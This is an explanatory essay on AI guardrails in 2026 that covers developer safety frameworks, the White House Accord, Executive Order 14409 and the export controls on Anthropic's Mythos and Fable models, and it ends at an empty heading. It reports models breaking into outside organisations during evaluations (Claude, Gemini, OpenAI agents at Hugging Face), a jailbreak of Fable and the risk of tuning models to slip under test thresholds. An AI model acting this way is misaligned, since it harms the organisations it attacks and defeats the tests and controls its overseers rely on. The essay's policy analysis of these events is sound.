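# Guardrails for frontier AI: who sets them, who controls them and who answers for them

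## What guardrails are and where they are set

A guardrail is any limit on what an AI model can do, what people may use it for, or what its maker may release it to do. Some guardrails are part of the model itself, which its maker has trained to refuse certain requests. Others are filters, contract terms, company policies, statutes or promises between governments. The subject drew far more political attention in 2026, after several companies found that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Most of the dispute is about who should set the limits. Some people would leave that to the companies, some to the president and his agencies, and some to legislatures that send in outside examiners. Others want development to stop until somebody shows how to control the systems it produces.

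A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer is the company that adjusts these numbers by training the program on very large amounts of text and other data, and that decides on the model's release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the developers at the centre of most of the events of 2026.

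A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best of its time. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the Trump administration, uses a definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* under which such models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It says this makes the term a moving benchmark. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, once better models appear. The US government also has a narrower term, "covered frontier model". Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models fall under this term based on a classified test of cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming skill in biology but none in hacking would not be covered.

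A safeguard is a specific protective measure, such as a filter on a model's answers or a lock on the servers that hold its weights. Control authority is the power to set, change, lift or enforce a guardrail, or to stop a model's training, release or use. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it, and those who hold control authority do not always have that duty.

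### From training to recall

A frontier model begins with a training run, and the developer decides whether to go ahead with it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the start moved from November to January, and Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if it was still unsatisfied then. He wanted time to secure the weights and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend, and he said that no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic was exercising control with very little accountability, since no public body had asked for the delay or was prepared to penalise the company for starting on time. Shareholders could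 have sold in response, but the shares closed 15.9% up that day, for whatever reason.

Companies use a trained model internally before releasing it to the public. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and cites Anthropic's figure that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. A model can therefore speed up work on its successor. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a small limit Anthropic has set on this use, an experimental 14-day wait between the end of a frontier-advancing model's training and its first use in research on making later models more capable.

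Outsiders usually get involved at the testing stage, by agreement with the developer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Executive Order 14409 adds a voluntary window of up to 30 days for federal agencies to examine a covered frontier model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, but neither arrangement lets the agencies stop a release.

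Tests need guardrails too. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes several incidents that began as evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies during a cybersecurity test, in one case by guessing passwords. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its Muse model reach the internet while an outside firm, Irregular, was testing it.

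The developer also formally decides whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In June, however, it had released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, instead of opening it to everyone as planned. OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with officials, and the administration cleared the broad launch only in July.

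After release, the guardrails available depend largely on where the model runs. Most customers of a closed model send their requests to machines that the developer or a cloud company operates, so the developer can screen requests, refuse them and close accounts. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own limits. *United States*, Tam's guide for developers and their business partners, advises companies to restrict what AI systems are permitted to do and to keep a way to suspend their autonomous functions.

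Customers can alter a closed model only as far as the developer allows. A developer gives up most of this control by releasing an open-weight model, which means publishing the model's trained parameters. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes how customers can run such models on their own infrastructure and modify them for their own tasks. These modifications can include training a model to stop refusing requests.

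The last stage is recall, and the best-documented case involves two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed both under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer, which in practice turned a restriction on some users into a recall. On 26 June the government let a first set of US organisations use Mythos again, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, according to a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the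 government on standards and releases for future models too. An order of this kind works because the developer can cut off access, so it could not have recalled weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

For a model from a US developer, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Stage | Decision | Who decides at present |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Start, delay or stop the run | Developer |
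| Internal use | Put the model to work on code and research | Developer |
| Testing | Choose the tests and act on the results | Developer; outside evaluators and federal agencies examine by agreement |
| Release | Set the date and the first users | Developer, sometimes at the government's request |
| Customer use | Serve or refuse requests, close accounts | Developer, and the business that builds on the model |
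| Modification | Retrain the model or remove its safeguards | Developer if the model is closed; anyone with a copy if it is open-weight |
| Recall | Withdraw or restore access | Developer, or the Commerce Department through export controls; nobody for copies already downloaded |

### Six layers and one request

Guardrails come in layers that work differently on the same request. For example, a user might ask a closed frontier model to find a way into a hospital's network and write a program that would break in.

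The first guardrail applied to the request is the model's trained behaviour. After pretraining, the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings that favour refusing such requests, so it will probably decline. Refusal is not guaranteed, because it is a statistical tendency and a different wording can produce a different answer.

The developer puts filters around the model, which are separate programs that check the request and the answer and can block either. It also sets access limits, which determine who may use the model. These matter because the hospital's own security team might send much the same request for good reasons. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a group of key partners who were to use it to secure critical software, and it built Fable for the public as a version of the same model with extra guardrails. In principle, a vetted defender could then get help that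 a stranger could not. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found what it said was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails that gave the user Mythos-level capabilities, and that this finding led to the June export controls. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar work-arounds. That may be a fair defence of the company, but it does little to show that the guardrails were effective.

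Terms of use are a contract between the developer and the customer. They typically forbid attacks on other people's systems, but they do not affect what the model answers. The developer can close the account of a customer who breaks them, though this does little to stop an attacker who can open another.

Company policy shapes guardrails before anyone uses the model. A developer's frontier safety framework is its written policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It may set a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Once tests show that a new model has passed the threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. These earlier decisions determine how strong the filter is in the hospital case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that misuse for a cyberattack depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place,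 and how they test them". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) treats this reliance on developers as a problem, because companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and it proposes federal examiners in response.

The law acts on people and companies, mostly after the event. Breaking into the hospital's computers is a federal crime whoever wrote the code, and the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which the offender used AI. Other laws apply to developers. Since January 2026, California's has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties on developers of the most capable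 general-purpose models.

International undertakings are furthest from the request. They are promises that governments make to each other, or that companies make to several governments at once. For example, the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. If the attacker were in one country and the hospital in the other, officials might use the hotline to share information once the damage had begun, but it would not change the answer the attacker received.

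All of this assumes a user with bad intentions, which does not fit the testing incidents of 2026 well. Nobody had asked Claude or Gemini to attack those particular companies. There was no customer account for the developer to close, and the filters that screen public requests were not designed for a model that leaves its test environment. The only safeguards were the model's training and the isolation of the test environment, and in these cases they were not enough.

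### How the layers accumulated

The first formal promises date from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to test their models before release with the help of outside experts, protect unreleased model weights, and share information about risks. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government.

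At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks in which they would specify the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The company promises of 2023 and 2024 did not depend on the order, so they remained unchanged, still with no agency to enforce them. The state laws, Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since been added. The accord is a voluntary statement that Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September 2026.

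Nobody designed this system as a whole. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later his Commerce Department used a different power to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Gold took the episode as a sign that there is no consistent regulatory framework. Congress could create one, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus there in early December on the core rules, or on whether federal rules should displace state rules.

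Ordinary legal principles settle some conflicts between the layers. A contract cannot permit what a statute forbids, and a valid federal law overrides a state law that contradicts it. These principles do not settle cases where an official asks for a release that the developer's safety policy rules out, or where a customer's contract allows a use that the model's training leads it to refuse. Different bodies built the layers for different purposes, and no document ranks them all or specifies who prevails when they conflict.

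## The case for letting companies set and check their own guardrails

Some people see little harm in the lack of a ranking because they think developers should have the last word on their own models. President Trump took this position on 29 September 2026, after he and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "They're going to police themselves," he said (The Korea Times, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, 2026). Robles (2026) reported the same day, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, that Vice President JD Vance had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

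Supporters of this view give different reasons for it. Trump's main reason is speed. He promised that day never to "stifle" the technology, and he described a race with China in which there is no second place. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, talks more about trust, and said the Accord was meant to assure customers that AI "works in the way that we intend". Most of the theory comes from free-market institutes. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments can deal with any problems later. He made an exception for cases where someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Much of the current dispute is over whether frontier models fall under that exception.

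A company could sign the Accord without accepting the whole philosophy behind it. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion" (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

### Why leave it to the developers

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. They hold the weights, the training data and the logs, and they employ the people who built the models. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins in its own evaluation records, which no agency had, and OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases are good evidence that developers have the information, but weaker evidence that they alone should act on it, since an examiner with a legal right of access could read the same logs. Being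 close to the model also didn't let Anthropic's staff prevent the damage, because they learned of the break-ins only afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates the complaint that law moves too slowly. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they began to apply in August 2025. A developer can change a filter in an afternoon. But a legislature can require developers to have adequate safeguards and leave the engineering to them, or let an agency update the details. The argument is therefore strong against detailed technical statutes and much weaker against a general, enforceable duty.

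Defenders also point out that developers already face punishment when things go wrong. A company whose product causes harm may be liable for negligence, and one that misleads its customers may face an action for deception. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence* (2026) lists state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and private plaintiffs among those investigating alleged AI harms with growing aggressiveness. Customers can also leave, though this works best when the customer is the one who gets hurt and can tell why. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying from a more careful supplier. Lawsuits also come after the event, so they are little help if the damage is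 larger than the developer could pay for.

The argument against licensing is that an official who can withhold permission to release a model can ask the developer for things in return that no statute lets him demand. Frontier models answer questions about politics, religion and history for very large numbers of people, so an agency might make it known that certain answers would slow an approval, without issuing an order that a court could review. American regulators have faced similar accusations. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the gun-rights group to proceed with a suit alleging that New York's financial regulator had used her authority over insurers to make them drop the group as a client.

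Regulation could also protect established companies from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. A company with thousands of staff can afford an approval process that would put a small one out of business. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models, critics suspected him of wanting to keep competitors out.

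These objections to official discretion are serious, but fixed criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would partly address them. Approval systems for drugs and aircraft have such protections. Officials can also use leverage without a licensing law, as they had already done with the June export controls on Anthropic's two models.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A company that sets its own guardrails needs a way to decide when they apply. A frontier safety framework does this with a conditional rule. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will not take a certain step until it has put certain safeguards in place and a named person or group has agreed.

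The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of several dangers, including cyberattacks. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model that reached the High threshold. For a model that reached Critical, it committed to having them during development as well.

Suppose the company is testing a new model's hacking ability. Its staff set it to work on practice networks and try hard to draw out its best performance, since a weak test would make the model look safer than it is. They compare the results with the written threshold. If the model has reached High, engineers prepare safeguards such as filters, vetted access and better protection for the weights. The Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees, then reviews the evidence on the capability and the safeguards and makes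 a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

Supporters of self-regulation like that it burdens only models that tests show to be dangerous, whereas a licensing system would delay harmless models too. Writing the rule down in advance also helps, because it is easier to agree on a threshold before there is a finished product and a launch date.

However, the company fills in every part of the rule. It picks the threshold, designs the test, judges whether the safeguards suffice and appoints the people who decide. An error in any of these can let a dangerous model through even when everyone follows the procedure. A safeguard required only at release also does nothing to stop a model from breaking out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. And the company can rewrite the framework. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements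 if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one reckless competitor could lead OpenAI to loosen its own rule.

### What the six companies signed

The Accord is a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, including the principle at the start that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories promise four layers of controls and audits:

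1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and their alignment, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal checking team. This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
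3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. An outside body assesses the same question, whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee oversees the teams and the auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking commits the companies to a result, while the rest of the page is mostly about procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such break-ins in the preceding months. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the other measures or had previously promised them.

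Besides Amodei and Zuckerberg, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Altman did not sign, but he said in a television interview that day that the company was "pacing" its progress. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the voluntary commitments of 2023, so the new promises cover fewer of the big cloud providers than the old ones did, even though the text refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models".

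The signatories also committed to meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Unlike a voluntary accord, a statute could protect them from that charge.

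The signatories say that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They do not ask for such a law now or name a date or event that should prompt one.

The Accord sets no common capability thresholds, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing methodology. The companies do not promise to publish what the auditors find, and they face no penalty under the Accord for breaking their commitments. Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord gives neither the auditor nor the board committee the power to stop a release.

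The phrase "as intended" limits the Accord further. If a developer intends its filter to block nine out of ten requests for help with a cyberattack, and the filter does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was working as intended. The Accord gives nobody outside the company the job of deciding whether nine out of ten is good enough.

### The December timetable

For two months the promises had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House issued a statement afterwards. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives its main terms:

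| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls against unexpected access to digital systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

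The companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors, and they committed to the minimum standards, but they only aim to hold the committee meetings. The auditors are also due a month before the standards they would presumably check, which is a little odd. Reuters lists no date for a first audit report.

Still, this is more than the companies had offered in September. Anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. The dates also make self-policing less private than Trump's phrase implies, because officials helped set them and would be embarrassed if the companies ignored them.

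### The comparison with financial audit

Much of the Accord's appeal comes from its resemblance to corporate accounting, which also uses auditors, internal controls and a board committee. Investors rely on audited accounts even though the company pays the auditor. They have some reason to, because the United States has imposed other rules on auditors over about ninety years.

In the 1930s, after the stock market crash, Congress required independent audits for companies that sell securities to the public. The arrangement failed badly at Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing that income if it audited Enron candidly. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put several of the conditions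 below in place.

| Condition | Audit of a US listed company after 2002 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | Federal law | Voluntary promise |
| Standard applied | Accounting rules that the company does not write | The company's own intentions, until shared standards exist |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | Unspecified; an independent board committee oversees the auditor |
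| Conflicts of interest | The auditor may not own the client's shares or sell it many kinds of consulting | No rule |
| Who checks the auditor | An oversight board that can inspect audit firms and punish them | Nobody |
| Who sees the result | Investors and the public, in the annual report | The board committee |
| Consequences of a false report | Lawsuits, regulatory penalties and, for executives who knowingly certify false accounts, prison | None stated |

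The Accord most resembles financial auditing in its board committee. It differs much more on standards and publication, which probably matter most. Accountants can say that a company has overstated its profit because they share a definition of profit, but no comparable definition of a safe frontier model exists yet. Even an honest AI auditor would have to rely largely on the client's own account of what safety requires. And since the report goes to the board, customers and legislators may never learn that the auditor had doubts.

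Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading its own. His description does not quite fit the text, which calls for an outside auditor and does not mention competitors inspecting one another. But peer review is a real alternative, and other industries have tried it with very different results.

Before 2002, the big accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around the time of Enron's collapse. Peer review has a better record in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which rates plants after sending teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect them. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it had done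 much to improve safety. The utilities had a strong motive, since one more accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, and they knew the inspectors were backed by a federal regulator that could shut a reactor.

The chemical industry had no such backing for Responsible Care, the safety and environmental programme it began in the United States after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. They suggested that firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, because it did not punish them for falling short. AI developers, like nuclear operators, are exposed to one another's accidents, but the Accord is structured more like Responsible Care.

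### The reply that this is a first step

Defenders of the Accord don't generally claim it is complete. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards and, in a post, "a significant positive step". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that it balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. On this view, companies should first find out which controls and audits work, and legislators can later make those that do compulsory. The history of financial auditing gives this some support, because many American companies paid for audits before Congress required them.

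One possible next step is the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes independent third-party evaluation and, according to Crowell & Moring, many of the Accord's principles. Another is a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which the administration may let the industry establish, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such an organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version with those powers would fill several of the gaps in the table, but without them it would only be a committee of the companies it was meant to restrain.

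Critics doubt that there is time for this, or that companies will want to go further once the pressure eases. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the competition that he thinks drives developers to unsafe decisions. The critics get some support from the commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, which also included outside testing. Several states have since passed laws on frontier models, but three years later Congress has not made outside testing compulsory.

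## The case for executive control over which models are released

With no such law, the president's officials have acted on their own. In June 2026 they forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to keep one of its own from the general public. Many people disliked how they did it, but there is a serious argument that the executive should make such decisions, and it starts from the kind of harm involved.

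The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which is very critical of the administration, lists frozen payment networks and hospitals forced to shut among the possible results of cyberattacks that use a frontier model. The government is already responsible for defending the country against such attacks and for keeping weapons technology from its adversaries. A developer's directors answer to shareholders, who may profit from an early release and would bear only a small part of the harm if a power grid failed.

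Developers know their own models best but know much less about who might use them in an attack. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is trying to obtain a particular model, or that a weakness the model can find also exists in a weapons system. The agency cannot publish this, and often cannot tell a company whose staff lack security clearances.

A recent example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 2 December 2026 the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat.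 The agencies did not name the affected systems, presumably to avoid telling attackers where to look. The episode is good evidence that the government has expertise worth consulting, but weaker evidence that it should control releases, because the companies came forward and the published account mentions no order to withhold a model.

Another argument for executive control is speed. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a single executive can act more decisively and secretly than an assembly can. Congress needs months or years to pass a law, and a court has to wait for somebody to sue. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to restrict Anthropic's models. But the need for speed supports a power to pause a model in an emergency more than it supports permanent control over every release, and Congress can grant that emergency power in advance. When President Truman seized the steel mills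 in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that urgency did not give him an authority that Congress had withheld.

### What the order of 2 June provides

The administration had been moving towards review for some weeks before Executive Order 14409. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier emphasis on rapid innovation. An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected that draft as a threat to innovation, and the Brennan Center notes that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

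The final order gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test and a voluntary framework around it. The text in the Federal Register is short, and is easiest to follow by imagining a developer with an unfinished model that is very good at finding software flaws.

The developer can first ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA uses the classified benchmark to decide, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so the company might learn the decision but not how they reached it.

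If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The framework is supposed to protect the company's secrets during this time. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order includes rural hospitals and community banks among the operators that need such help.

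The order sets no deadline for officials to finish their tests and no procedure for handling disagreements about the results. It also doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the model may stay with the partners before everyone else can use it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* corrects a common misreading by noting that the 30 days run before release to partners, not the public. A model could therefore complete the 30 days and still be months from public release.

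Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but the clause does not forbid them to use powers that Congress granted elsewhere, and section 5 expressly preserves the agencies' existing authority. The June export controls were therefore politically awkward for the administration but did not contradict the text. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept its model for 60 days.

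### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete. Officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff briefed companies the next day. As the meeting approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to sources in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. That is strange, since the order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers".

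Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that there was no plan to publish the White House's AI framework and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Semafor expected the framework to follow the evaluations already under way. Its scope is known only secondhand, from a Politico report relayed in Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. According to that report, the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. Since most of those top products are closed, this would in practice leave out most open-weight models.

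The White House framework for testing AI models was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies did not have to disclose whether they had taken part, though Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may share its model with a foreign government. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

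The public also no longer gets the reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been publishing on the models it tests. In June officials told the center to pause the reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The secrecy of the AI review framework has brought together people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that bigger companies received. Nolan (2026) relays a worry in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026),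 which favours free markets, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or even the names of the companies invited. An evaluation is supposed to let people trust a model they cannot test themselves, but it can hardly do that if they know nothing about the evaluation.

Semafor's columnist defends the process. He thinks nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the process is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence. The government would want to keep that head start private. Secrecy also has a technical purpose, because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold.

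These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding the categories of capability that trigger a review, the time limits or the rules for choosing partners. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and points to export controls as a precedent for doing it more openly. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds above which controls applied, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified. AI capabilities are harder to quantify than key lengths, so a public threshold would be less precise, but developers would still know roughly when to expect a review.

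### The export controls on Anthropic

The framework did not yet exist when the government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found the apparent way around Fable's guardrails and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to senior officials. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic.

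Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes the letter from a copy Bloomberg obtained. The bar on foreign nationals was a licence requirement, in force "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic shut out its American users too because it could not reliably sort customers by nationality at short notice. It called the action disproportionate and said applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

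Outsiders have had trouble judging who was right. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that almost everything public was second-hand, much of it from interested parties. At least one security researcher who had seen the Amazon work described it as defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". According to another account, which rested on a single source, officials worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

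The legal instrument was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lutnick's letter relied on two authorities. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a section of the export regulations allows controls where goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, found three things new about this use of them:

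- Commerce appeared to treat a model itself as the controlled item. An earlier rule, which the administration had declined to enforce, applied to a model's weights.
- It treated remote use as an export, although the weights never left Anthropic's control. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.
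- It applied a rule about particular countries to foreigners everywhere, including those from allied countries.

An export control was also poorly suited to the danger because it restricts access by nationality. If anyone could get around Fable's guardrails, an American criminal could do it as easily as a foreign one.

Anthropic had poor options for challenging the decision. It could apply for licences, and the export regulations let an affected company appeal within the same department, to the under secretary who runs the responsible bureau. Going to court is harder than usual because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada,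 sued, arguing among other things that the directive went beyond the government's statutory authority. The controls ended that same month, which removed most of what Legion wanted a court to stop.

Anthropic relied mainly on negotiation, and its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models in return for the promises of cooperation described earlier, without ever having had to defend its reading of the law.

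### The staged release of GPT-5.6

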